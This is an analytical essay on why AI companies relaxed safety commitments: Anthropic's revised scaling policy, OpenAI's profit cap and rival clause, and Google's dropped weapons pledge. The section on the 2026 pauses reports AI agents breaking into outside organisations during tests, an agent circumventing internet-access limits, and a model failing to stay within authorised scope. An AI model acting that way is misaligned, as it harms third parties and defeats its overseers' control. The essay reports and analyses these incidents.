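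Anthropic could have avoided the problem quietly by writing an easily met definition of ASL-4, which it had never defined in full. It considered this but decided that doing so would go against the policy's purpose. Williams and Freund, who had already doubted that the company would ever really pause, thought an open change was better than a promise it would not keep. This is a good defence of Anthropic's candour, but it leaves open whether pausing alone would do any good.

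### A small model of a lone pause

Suppose we measure everything in percentage points of the chance of a catastrophe. A pause by one company has four relevant quantities:

- *c* is the risk that the pause removes directly.
- *l* is the risk that it adds, because the company loses influence and does less safety research.
- *q* is the chance that it prompts regulation which would not otherwise have come.
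- *d* is the risk that this regulation would remove.

The pause lowers the total risk if

*c* + *qd* > *l*

With *c* = 1, *l* = 2 and *d* = 10, the pause is harmful unless it affects regulation, because it removes one point of risk and adds two. Regulation removes ten points, so *q* must be more than 10% for the pause to reduce risk overall. At 5% the pause adds a net half point of risk, and at 20% it removes one point.

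These numbers are invented, and fairly small changes to them can reverse the answer:

| Change to the example | *q* must exceed |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Rivals replace the missing model at once (*c* = 0) | 20% |
| The pause removes more risk directly (*c* = 2) | 0% |
| The company loses more influence (*l* = 4) | 30% |
| Regulation is half as useful (*d* = 5) | 20% |

The model describes a pause, but Anthropic gave up a promise to pause, and a promise can do good even if the company never has to act on it. Anthropic says its old policy pushed it to build better filters against misuse for biological weapons. If *q* is 5%, a pause would add half a point of risk, and if there is a 30% chance the company ever has to pause, the promise adds an expected 0.15 points. The promise is still worth making if it leads the company to prepare safeguards that remove more risk than that, even though the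 pause itself would be harmful.

This only works if employees believe the promise. Karnofsky answers that the higher targets were too remote to motivate anyone and were starting to distort the company's safety work.

### Which numbers are in dispute

Anthropic's claim about who sets the pace implies that *c* is small. This is plausible where rivals are a few months behind. Anthropic still has a duty to delay when it has a clear lead, which suggests it accepts that holding a model back removes real risk if nobody else can build it soon.

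But *c* also includes the danger that someone steals the model. If a company cannot protect its weights, a hostile state may steal its most advanced system, a risk the company avoids by not training the model. Rivals may eventually create the same danger, but a state that has to build the model itself will probably get it later than one that can copy it. The argument that rivals will carry on regardless is therefore a weaker reason to loosen security safeguards than to loosen safeguards against misuse by customers.

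Anthropic's estimate of *l* seems too high as stated. It wrote that responsible developers would "lose their ability to do safety research", but a company that paused training would still have its staff and existing models. Its research would become less relevant as competitors built more advanced models, which could be a serious loss after two years but would hardly matter after a month.

A company can also lose influence by loosening a promise. Williams and Freund wrote that eleven other companies had adopted safety frameworks like Anthropic's, and feared that some would use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken theirs without adding the new reports and public goals. They also noted that some people had lost trust in Anthropic's commitments. The competition argument is that Anthropic would lose influence by pausing, but any influence it loses by withdrawing the promise weakens that argument.

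The most important disagreement is about *q*. Williams and Freund argued that a pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have prompted joint action. They did not expect the same reaction to a report in which the company called the risk unacceptable and released the model anyway. A pause is costly, so it gives outsiders more reason to believe that the company takes the risks seriously.

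Karnofsky expects nearly the opposite. He thought that in the politics of early 2026, a company that paused alone would look deluded and alarmist, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also thinks that a company leading the race is in a better position to propose that everyone stop. On this view, *q* could be negative. If a pause made regulation five points less likely, the pause in the example would add 1.5 points of risk, compared with one point if it had no political effect.

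He does not rule out a company pausing alone in future. He objects to fixing in advance when it would pause, because a company may lose confidence that its model is safe long before it can convince anyone else that the model is dangerous. This is a strong objection to the old policy, which tied the pause to what Anthropic could show about its own models, regardless of whether outsiders would find the evidence persuasive.

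Karnofsky also denies that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that neither raced. He argues that some companies close to the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. But players in a prisoner's dilemma would do the same, so his conclusion follows only if these companies would also rather race than have everyone stop.

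Anthropic's policy is less pessimistic, because it attributes the change to "a collective action problem", which implies that all the companies could gain by acting together. If most rivals would prefer a joint slowdown, Anthropic was right to keep its duty to match careful competitors, since a promise to stop when they stop could help bring one about. But if some rivals would refuse any such deal, only governments can make them stop. Williams and Freund accepted that the collective action problem is real, but concluded that, by its own reasoning, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation.

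### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI had added a provision about its rivals' behaviour to its rules ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said that if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI might adjust its own requirements. Fortune (2025) reported that the provision drew criticism.

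The full terms in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* are narrower than the summary Fortune quoted. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that a rival has developed or released such a system. It may then relax its safeguards in that area only if it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

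OpenAI uses the argument more cautiously than Anthropic in one respect. Its requirements stay in force until a rival has actually behaved badly, whereas Anthropic withdrew its promise because of a situation it expected. But OpenAI's clause is weak because it sets the standard by comparison with the rival. If every company adopted it, each could loosen its requirements until it was only slightly more careful than the least careful developer. The condition on overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether that condition is met.

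Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause. Its internal safety group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when judging whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The framework requires OpenAI to admit publicly when it adjusts its requirements, but doesn't clearly require this when the group judges existing safeguards sufficient because the baseline risk is higher.

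### Google's pledge on weapons

In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon drone programme, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms. Google removed it on 4 February 2025. In a company post about the new principles, *Responsible AI* (2025), Demis Hassabis, co-founder and head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, described a global competition for leadership in AI and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development". In place of the list, Google promised human oversight, due diligence and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

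Google's use of the argument is weaker than Anthropic's. Anthropic's old promise could have stopped it from training new models, so keeping the promise might have made it fall behind the frontier. Google's pledge limited what it would build with its models, and the company had stayed near the frontier under it for almost seven years. Hassabis and Manyika could reasonably reply that democratic governments need the best AI for their defence. But that is a reason for some company to supply those governments, and Google would need to explain why other companies could not do it well enough.

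The pledge may also have been meant to keep those who made it from taking part in work they thought wrong. Someone who thinks it wrong to help build autonomous weapons can refuse even if refusing doesn't reduce the total number of weapons. The argument from competition is a good objection to a promise meant to lower total risk, but a much weaker one to a promise not to take part.

### The pauses of 2026

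Within months of version 3.0, both Anthropic and OpenAI had stopped some of their work without waiting for their rivals. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company responded by pausing part of its training for two weeks and keeping its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

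After an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access in September, OpenAI went further and announced a pause on other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

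These decisions count against the general claim that a company gains nothing by stopping alone. The danger came from the companies' own systems, so *c* was large. If OpenAI stops its agents from attacking outsiders, the benefit remains even if a competitor keeps training. OpenAI also seems to have lost little by pausing in August, since it began to release GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship, six days after lifting the hold. With *l* close to zero, a pause is worthwhile even if it has no effect on regulation.

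The two companies' decisions to stop are poor evidence that either would accept a large competitive loss for safety. Both had ordinary business reasons to stop, because a model that breaks into other people's computers exposes its maker to lawsuits and is hard to sell.

The pauses are also weak evidence about *q*. On 29 September, six large technology companies signed an accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors, but it was voluntary, and the break-ins probably did more than the pauses to bring it about. Karnofsky predicted that a company that paused alone would look alarmist, but he was writing about a time when outsiders had little evidence of danger, and by September they could read about actual attacks.

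Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, makes the same division as version 3.0. Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate internationally. Of these, Anthropic committed to act alone only on the evaluators. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reported that Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

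Altman's pledge is a small piece of evidence that a unilateral commitment can lead a rival to follow, at least when it requires little sacrifice. Kaplan's remark to TIME, read broadly, would rule out such commitments, so it is better understood as a remark about those that require large sacrifices. A unilateral promise to slow down would have been a much harder test, and Anthropic did not make one.

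### Weeks and years

The pauses of 2026 lasted for weeks, or until engineers had fixed a known fault. The old policy could have required Anthropic to wait for safeguards that nobody had yet built, which Karnofsky thought might take years. This difference matters in the model. Suppose a pause still removes one point of risk directly, but lost influence adds 0.05 points for every week it lasts. A two-week pause then adds only 0.1 points, and a pause of up to 20 weeks is worthwhile even if it has no chance of prompting regulation. A two-year pause adds 5.2 points, so with *d* still at 10, it is worthwhile only if the chance of prompting regulation exceeds 42%.

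The competition argument is strong against an open-ended pause but weak against a short one, even though a company that pauses probably does not lose influence at a steady rate and a longer pause might remove more risk directly. Anthropic had a good reason to stop promising to pause alone until its safeguards were ready. But it could have promised a pause with a time limit, perhaps three months, to improve its safeguards, publish its evidence and ask rivals and governments to act.

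Version 3.0 contains no such promise. Williams and Freund suggested other commitments that Anthropic could have kept whatever its rivals did, such as minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, or board approval before deploying models above a certain capability. Neither would have required Anthropic to fall behind, so the argument from competition does not explain why it left them out.

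## The argument that the old structure fitted an earlier world

In May 2025, OpenAI announced that it would end its profit cap. In a letter to employees, which OpenAI published, Sam Altman cited the need for money but also argued that the company's structure belonged to a world that no longer existed. He recalled the founders "staring at each other around a kitchen table" and wondering what to research, with no products or business model in mind and no idea that they would need hundreds of billions of dollars of compute. The cap, he wrote, "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but didn't in a world of many great AGI companies.

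Anthropic made a similar argument in February 2026. It had written its Responsible Scaling Policy hoping that governments would come to share its concern about AI, and it said politics had since moved the other way.

### How the argument works

The argument is that a rule is justified by the conditions it was made for, that those conditions have gone, and that the rule has therefore lost its purpose. For example, a low speed limit outside a school protects no pupils once the school has closed.

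The argument can fail even if conditions have changed, because a rule may have more than one purpose. If the original reason for a speed limit is gone, the limit may still be needed because the road also passes a hospital.

The strength of this argument also depends on what the authors knew when they wrote the rule. If the facts later changed in a way that nobody expected, the authors have a good excuse for revising it. If the facts were always the same and the authors misjudged them, the rule may still be a bad one, but outsiders can reasonably ask why the authors' judgement is better now. If the authors expected the change and wrote the rule to last through it, they can't call the rule obsolete because the change has happened.

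### What OpenAI's founders did not foresee

Altman's history is mostly about 2015, but OpenAI adopted the cap in 2019. By then its leaders knew they needed billions of dollars, and they designed the cap to help raise the money. What the founders failed to foresee in 2015 is a reason for the 2019 change. To explain why OpenAI had to remove the cap in 2025, Altman needs to point to something its leaders still had not foreseen in 2019.

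One change that could explain why the old structure no longer fitted is the amount of money OpenAI needed, since it at first expected to raise only about $10 billion. Another is its move into products, which it was not working on in 2019. But it is hard to see why that move would make a profit cap obsolete, because the cap applied to an investor's returns whether the money came from AGI or from chatbot subscriptions.

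Altman did not treat products as a problem for the cap at the time. Bove (2023) reported in *Sam Altman says he can imagine ways that ChatGPT ‘breaks capitalism’* that he still presented OpenAI's unique structure as a strength after ChatGPT had become a success and Microsoft had invested another $10 billion. Three months later, in testimony quoted in Not for Private Gain, he told Congress that the cap was one of the safeguards that kept OpenAI focused on its mission.

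### What the cap was for

The better-known purpose of the cap was to share the wealth. In 2020 Altman said a successful AGI company might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", meaning everything of value that anyone on Earth could ever reach. He thought it would clearly be wrong for one group of investors to have all of it.

Altman was right that a profit cap matters most if one company wins. Suppose AGI could do work worth $10 trillion a year to its customers, at a cost of $1 trillion. A single supplier could charge close to $10 trillion and keep almost $9 trillion as profit. If five companies sold equally good systems, they would undercut one another, and the total price might fall towards $1 trillion. The public would then get most of the benefit through cheap services, and a charity would have little excess profit to share out.

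Three or four companies can still all earn enormous profits, though, if their products differ, customers find it hard to switch, or nobody else can afford the data centres.

The cap also had a safety purpose. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* said the cap kept the company from having an incentive to "capture value without bound" and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous. It mentioned sharing the benefits only in brackets. The safety purpose still applies when a company has many competitors. If anything, competition adds to the pressure to release a model before testing it properly.

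In practice the cap was probably a weak safeguard against haste. A company far below its cap still earns money for investors with every sale, and it may rush because it fears losing customers, however much its investors could eventually collect. Elon Musk made a related point when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI, saying that a cap's significance "depends on how high the cap is" and that a company with a "super high" one is really a for-profit, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026). But the weakness he described comes from the height of the cap and would exist even if OpenAI had no competitors.

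### Rivals and large profits in the early documents

OpenAI's leaders were thinking about rivals before they created the cap. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety. It promised to stop competing with a careful project and start helping it, typically once that project had a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. When it announced the cap in 2019, OpenAI added that it was willing to merge with such an organisation even if its investors received nothing.

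The announcement also predicted that success would create "orders of magnitude more value" than the company would owe to its investors and employees.

Altman's memory that one effort might have dominated fits both documents fairly well. Neither clearly describes several companies succeeding at about the same time. Many projects could compete to build AGI and only one succeed, and the Charter's promise makes most sense if one project is about to get there well before the rest. Google's DeepMind had also been the clear leader when OpenAI began.

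This argument is harder to reconcile with what Altman said in March 2023, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he expected "many AGIs in the world" and thought this was good, according to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. In the same answer, he praised OpenAI's unusual structure because it removed the incentive to capture unlimited value, and said he worried about people who had that incentive. He also agreed that AGI could return much more than 100 times an investment. So two years before the letter, Altman already expected the world of many AGI companies that he later gave as the reason for dropping the cap, and he thought the cap suited it.

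He may have had good reasons to change his mind, since a world of many AGI companies was only a forecast in 2023 and OpenAI had strong competitors by 2025. But he does not explain in the letter why he drew the opposite conclusion from the same expectation. The company had also mentioned competition in its December 2024 post, mainly as a sign of OpenAI's influence and of how much money it would need. It did not suggest that competition had made the cap unnecessary.

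### If competition keeps profits ordinary, why remove the cap?

Altman's claim has another problem. If rivals hold profits down so that no investor reaches the cap, the cap is unnecessary but costs investors little. If investors do expect to reach it, OpenAI may make the kind of profits the cap was meant to share, and the cap is still needed.

Documents from Musk's lawsuit show how close Microsoft was to the cap on its return. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) described a January 2023 Microsoft memo that put the company's target return at $92 billion on a $13 billion investment. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported the same figure. Each investor's target return served as its cap.

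Microsoft's target was about seven times its investment. The University of Michigan invested $20 million much earlier and had a target of $2 billion, or 100 times its investment, according to The Next Web's *The University of Michigan invested 20 million dollars in OpenAI*. The memo also confirms, at least for Microsoft, the 20% yearly increase from 2025 that The Economist reported.

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft's stake became ordinary shares, which OpenAI valued at about $135 billion. That is well above Microsoft's $92 billion limit, and above the $110 billion the limit would have reached after one yearly increase. The comparison is rough, because $135 billion was the value of uncapped shares and Microsoft could not have collected it all at once. Even so, the limit plainly mattered to Microsoft. OpenAI was then worth about $500 billion, and investors valued it at $852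 billion five months later. They were not convinced that OpenAI's profits would be ordinary, even though there were now many AGI companies.

The trial also revealed what the nonprofit gave up. Under the 2023 agreement, the targets added up to $275 billion, and the nonprofit's own target was $6.08 billion. The nonprofit would also have received everything above $275 billion. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit law who testified for Musk, objected that the nonprofit's target was only about 2% of the total, but that figure doesn't include the money above $275 billion. The table compares the 2023 terms with the 26% stake the OpenAI Foundation received in 2025. For simplicity, it leaves out the yearly increases, investors who arrived after 2023, and the Foundation's warrant.

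| Total paid to all owners | Nonprofit's share under the 2023 terms | Foundation's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $275 billion | $6 billion | $72 billion |
| $500 billion | $231 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $731 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The nonprofit does better with 26% as long as OpenAI pays out less than about $363 billion in total. If every target had first grown by 20% a year for five years, this threshold would be about $904 billion.

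These numbers support the change better than anything in Altman's letter. Someone who believes that competition will keep OpenAI's profits modest should want the nonprofit to own a quarter of the company, because a claim only on extreme profits would probably be worthless. But if that belief is right, the investors made a bad bargain, because they gave up about a quarter of the ordinary profits to remove a limit they would never reach. They may have accepted this partly to get a simpler structure that the attorneys general would allow, but they probably also thought that very large profits were possible.

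Altman's best reply is that investors care about a very large win even when it is unlikely. Suppose an investor puts in $1 billion, with returns capped at 10 times the investment. The stake has a 20% chance of returning $5 billion and a 1% chance of returning $100 billion, and otherwise returns nothing. Without the cap, the average return is $2 billion. The cap cuts the $100 billion outcome to $10 billion, which lowers the average to $1.1 billion. An investor could therefore believe that competition will almost certainly hold profits down and still pay much less for a capped stake.

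Complexity lowers the price further, because investors have to work out what an unfamiliar contract is worth. Rivals make both problems worse. An investor who wants a share in AGI has to accept a dominant company's terms, but can refuse them if several other companies offer ordinary stock. Altman pointed out in his letter that Anthropic and xAI were already public benefit corporations, and in December 2024 OpenAI had wanted to raise money on "conventional terms like others in this space".

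This plausibly explains why the cap would be hard to keep if there were many AGI companies, but it is a different argument from the one in the letter. In the example, the cap costs the investor $0.9 billion, which is exactly what the nonprofit can expect to gain. The cap still does what its designers wanted, but keeping it costs OpenAI more because investors can take their money elsewhere. The explanation is therefore another version of the argument from cost, and its strength depends on what investors would have accepted.

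### Anthropic's claim about the political climate

In its post introducing RSP 3.0, Anthropic blamed the old policy's difficulties partly on an "anti-regulatory political climate" that put competitiveness and growth first. The conditions are tied more directly to the rule here than in Altman's case, because Anthropic had counted on governments to help with the strictest safeguards.

Anthropic's description of the climate is broadly fair but incomplete. In the same post, the company said that California, New York and the European Union had started to require AI developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, and that this was exactly what its policy was meant to encourage. Such laws still fall far short of the joint safeguards Anthropic had hoped for, and it saw little progress in the US federal government.

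The timing is more doubtful. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said that the poor outlook for regulation was not a very recent discovery and had not prompted the new policy. He had been pressing for the change for about a year, and he attributed it mainly to flaws in the old policy's design. He was speaking for himself, and his account doesn't contradict the company's, since a hostile climate can make a rule unworkable long before anyone rewrites it. But his account suggests that the old policy was changed more because it was badly designed than because the world had changed.

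In 2023 Karnofsky helped METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to develop the idea behind these policies. They considered that other companies might not follow, and their original proposal allowed a company to carry on if reckless rivals were rushing ahead. The company first had to exhaust other ways of preventing the danger, including intensive lobbying for regulation, and it also had to tell its employees, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe.

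The proposal assumed that a company would at some point know that its models were dangerous and could tell the world so. Anthropic's evidence on biological risk never became that clear, and Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to expect a single line between safe and dangerous models. The unclear evidence is a better reason to rewrite the policy than the political climate, because it shows that the planned remedy for an uncooperative world might not have worked.

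### Foreseen and unforeseen changes

If the people who wrote a rule foresaw a change, the change alone doesn't show that the rule is obsolete, because they chose the rule knowing the change might come. Anyone who wants to drop the rule needs a further reason, such as evidence that it does harm in the new conditions or is far more burdensome than its writers expected.

One clear example is the promise in OpenAI's Charter to help a rival that gets close to AGI first. The new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 do not mention this promise, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. Leaving out the promise does not necessarily withdraw it. But if OpenAI did withdraw it, the arrival of strong rivals would be a poor excuse, because the promise was about strong rivals. OpenAI could more reasonably argue that the promise gives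 no guidance when several companies are equally close, a situation the Charter did not address.

A general warning that the rules may change does not show that a later change was justified. In 2019 OpenAI hoped that its new structure would last until it had completed its mission, but said that it might update the details "as the world changes". That wording gave its leaders room to revise the profit cap, but did not specify which changes would justify a revision or how far it could go.

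Even when a company really didn't foresee a change, it matters whether the old conditions could return. Anthropic can restore its stricter policy within weeks if governments become more willing to act, but OpenAI can't easily restore a cap on returns from shares that investors bought without one, even if one company comes to dominate AGI after all.

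## The argument that looser rules serve the mission better

In the arguments from cost, competition and a changed world, looser rules are a concession the company had to make. Leaders have also made the bolder claim that the new arrangement serves the mission better than the old one did. OpenAI said this about its charity, Holden Karnofsky about Anthropic's safety policy, and Anthropic about its founders in the prospectus for its share offering. If the claim is right, a company should want the change even if it has plenty of money and no rivals.

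### A richer charity

In December 2024 OpenAI planned to take control of the business away from its nonprofit and give the nonprofit shares instead. It said this would create one of the best-resourced nonprofits in history. After OpenAI agreed to keep nonprofit control, Taylor (2025) repeated the claim in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*, writing that the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion. When the deal closed in October 2025, Taylor announced that the nonprofit would start with a $25 billion commitment to health research and "AI resilience", meaning technical work to limit the harm AI can do.

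Under the profit cap, the nonprofit had a small claim on ordinary profits and a claim on all profits above the other owners' limits. It exchanged both claims for 26% of the company and a warrant, so it became richer only if the shares and warrant were worth more than the claims it gave up.

That depends partly on how uncertain OpenAI's future is. The table compares a 26% stake with the 2023 terms, under which the nonprofit would have received about $6 billion of the first $275 billion and everything after that. It assumes OpenAI pays all owners in proportion until they reach their limits.

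| Total OpenAI pays its owners | Nonprofit's average share, 2023 terms | Average share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion for certain | $231 billion | $130 billion |
| $100 billion or $900 billion, equally likely | $317 billion | $130 billion |
| $50 billion or $350 billion, equally likely | $41 billion | $52 billion |

The first two rows have the same average payout, but the old claim is worth much more in the second because a claim on extreme profits gains a lot from very good outcomes and loses little from bad ones. The example leaves out the yearly rise in the limits, investors who arrived after 2023, and the warrant, all of which favour the new terms. Even so, a high value for the new stake does not show that the charity is better off.

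OpenAI's argument about timing is better. Taylor wrote that the nonprofit now has a path to major resources before AGI arrives, whereas its old claim would probably have paid out only afterwards. Money to protect hospitals and power grids from AI-assisted attacks is far more useful before the attacks start. A charity could also sensibly prefer a large sum now to a chance of a much larger one later.

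The more serious objection is that money for good causes does not replace authority over how AI is built. Suppose OpenAI is about to release a model that could help attackers shut down power grids. A board with authority over the company could hold the model back, whereas a charity with $25 billion could help grid operators defend themselves, which may take years and may fail. The model might also be dangerous in other ways that nobody has prepared for. Grants can reduce the danger from other companies' models, over which OpenAI's board has no authority. But OpenAI's mission concerns how AGI turns out, and in December 2024 the company was offering the nonprofit less influence over that outcome.

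The objection has less force against the deal OpenAI completed, because the Foundation got the shares and kept control. The shares may still affect how it uses that control. Taylor presented it as an advantage that the nonprofit grows richer as the company succeeds. By the same logic, a safety delay that cut OpenAI's value by $50 billion would cost the Foundation $13 billion that it could have spent on curing diseases. Under the 2023 terms, losing $50 billion in payouts would have cost the nonprofit about $1 billion if OpenAI's profits were modest, but the whole $50 billion if every other owner had already reached its limit. Caution therefore costs the charity more under the new terms when profits are modest, and less when they are very large.

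The Foundation's control over OpenAI may also not last as long as its money. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) said that if OpenAI's structure makes it hard to go public at a reasonable price, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify their October 2025 agreement. If they agreed to weaken the Foundation's powers, the result would be closer to the December 2024 plan, with a rich charity that has less say over the company.

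### Karnofsky's case against rigid promises

Karnofsky considers version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy an improvement rather than a regrettable necessity. In 2023 he hoped such policies would push companies to build safeguards urgently, give lawmakers tested practices to copy, and help people agree about the risks. He says getting companies to pause voluntarily was never a core goal. He therefore judges the old policy mainly by how it affected Anthropic's safety work.

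Karnofsky thinks the policy worked best on jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its limits. It required strong protection against people using Claude to make chemical or biological weapons, so researchers prioritized filters that detect dangerous requests. Many other teams then had to help. Engineers had to build the filters into the products and keep them running cheaply, others had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and companies that host Claude had to run the same filters. Without a public goal backed by the leadership, he thinks, only some teams would have made this a priority and the protection would have been weak. Even here, he is unsure the result was worth the effort.

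Security went less well. Anthropic concentrated on a few measures that make it harder to copy a model's weights, especially limits on how much data can leave its network. Karnofsky thinks these were a reasonable bet but worries that they took effort away from less interesting improvements that would have helped against many kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about whether the standard covered theft by skilled employees with authorised access to the weights. Karnofsky considers protecting against such theft unrealistic in the time they had.

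He had hoped the next level of safeguards would create urgency, but the urgency disappeared because nobody could see how to meet it. Anthropic could try approaches that were unlikely to work and would probably waste resources, or it could improve security gradually and hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

The old policy also put pressure on the company's judgement. Karnofsky wrote that declaring a model had crossed one of the next thresholds could be "extremely damaging to the company", because the policy would then require Anthropic to pause or slow down alone, and he saw little benefit to the public in that. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track, though he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

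Karnofsky's account of the pressure is fairly convincing, since an employee has little to gain from saying that his company's risk assessments were under pressure. His assurance that the assessments remained reasonable is weaker evidence, because people under pressure to reach a conclusion often find it reasonable, and he advised on the policy.

He concludes from this that a goal should be ambitious but achievable. Someone who aims for a personal record in a 5-kilometre race, he says, will probably run faster than someone who aims for the world record. The old policy had based its requirements on what would keep the risk low, whether or not anyone could meet them.

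The comparison helps explain what motivates people, but not how much protection is enough. If engineers cannot make a bridge strong enough for lorries, a more achievable target may help them build a better bridge, but lorries still should not cross it. Anthropic no longer has to meet the full standard before it proceeds, even though version 3.0 still recommends that standard to the industry, as Karnofsky could point out.

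### Drop the rule or change the judge

The pressure Karnofsky describes has two causes. A finding of danger would badly set Anthropic back, because it had promised to pause in that case, and Anthropic itself judged whether there was danger. He proposed to remove the first cause by dropping the promise. Someone who accepts everything he reports could instead propose to keep the promise and let outsiders judge the danger.

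| | Anthropic judges the danger | Outsiders judge the danger |
|---|---|---|
| A finding of danger requires a pause | The old policy | A pause rule with independent judges |
| A finding of danger requires a public report | Version 3.0, in most cases | Independent public warnings |

A restaurant owner who inspected his own kitchen would feel pressure to pass it. Most people would see that as a reason to have someone else do the inspecting, not to let dirty kitchens stay open.

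Karnofsky would have to answer that closing a dirty kitchen protects the diners, while one company pausing alone protects hardly anyone if its rivals carry on. If he is right, independent judges would only enforce a bad rule more reliably. This position is coherent, but it needs the argument from competition to justify dropping the pause. The argument from distortion only gives a reason not to trust the company's judgement.

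Independent reviewers would face the same unclear evidence about biological risk that Anthropic faced, and they might feel some of the same pressure if they depended on the company for money or access. Anthropic also argued that no well-established organisations existed to do wider reviews. Williams and Freund answered that the company could help create such organisations by committing to work with them, since a promised customer would give them a reason to exist.

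Karnofsky favours more outside review, which he calls experimental but potentially very important. So the two sides could agree on independent public warnings and still disagree about the pause. Anthropic has moved towards outside review since February 2026 by committing to independent evaluators, a commitment its prospectus repeats, according to thezvi. This suggests that a shortage of suitable organisations could be overcome, although nobody yet knows how much the evaluators will be free to publish.

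### What replaced the pledge

Version 3.0 replaced the pledge with two kinds of public document. One of these, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for the coming months and years in security, alignment (making models do what people intend), safeguards and policy. One goal is to start highly ambitious research projects on new forms of security. Anthropic says missing its goals would reflect poorly on the company.

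Karnofsky is fairly optimistic that this will be enough. He thinks the old policy worked mostly because everyone at Anthropic knew the leadership had publicly backed a goal, not because they feared a pause. Embarrassment, annoyed managers and poor performance reviews can still push people to meet the new goals. He admits it is an open question whether the Roadmap will work as well. But a company that chooses its own achievable targets can choose easy ones. Anthropic has said it will try not to weaken goals simply because it failed to meet them. That helps only if outsiders can tell whether it weakened a goal for that reason or because it changed its mind about what is useful.

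Risk Reports cover all of Anthropic's public models and any internal models it thinks pose significant extra risk. They assess the total danger and the danger Anthropic adds, and explain why the company decided to go ahead. Most of its staff can read the unredacted versions, and employees can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. Once a year, an outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, such as publishing a report on time, but this check can't show whether a report's conclusion was right.

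Williams and Freund, writing for themselves and not for GovAI, reacted badly to version 3.0 at first but then warmed to it. They valued its coverage of internal models, because a model can be dangerous before the public uses it. They also found that no other leading company explained its decisions in such a structured way. They thought the Roadmap made it easier to judge Anthropic's progress than the old, undefined standards had, and they liked a new promise to make a significant effort to match any rival's better safeguard if the cost is similar.

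Williams and Freund's main complaint was that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework", since it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. A Risk Report needs outside review only if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic deems the report significantly redacted. They also noted that the reports broadly match what companies are expected to provide under California's law and the European Union's code of practice, so Anthropic would probably have had to do some of the work anyway.

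The new system reduces the pressure on Anthropic's judgement but does not remove it. If Anthropic reported that its own models were unacceptably dangerous, it would still alarm customers, investors and regulators, even if the report did not stop any training. Anthropic also has a reason to find that a model falls just short of "highly capable", since the strictest remaining duties begin there. Karnofsky expects honesty to be easier when the consequences for the company are milder, and he is probably right. The best evidence for his view would be a Risk Report whose conclusion Anthropic clearly did not want.

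### Founders as guardians of the mission

Karnofsky wanted to give Anthropic more freedom to use its judgement. That judgement is likely to be the seven co-founders', since the Class F share described in the company's 2026 prospectus gives them a majority of general shareholder votes. Anthropic justifies the share by saying the co-founders are fit to guard its mission.

Before the filing became public, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes, and that the plan to grant them was meant to help insulate the leaders from shareholder pressure. Anthropic wrote seven drafts of its prospectus. According to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), the first draft had no founder share and left control with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and a later draft added Class F.

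Class F shares prevent other shareholders from outvoting the founders, so long as the founders agree. Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Financial Express lists nearly equal figures for the seven founders, so together they probably owned around 14%. Their share of the votes would have been somewhat higher, because partners such as Google and Amazon hold Class N shares, which normally have no vote. Without Class F, though, other shareholders could still have outvoted them.

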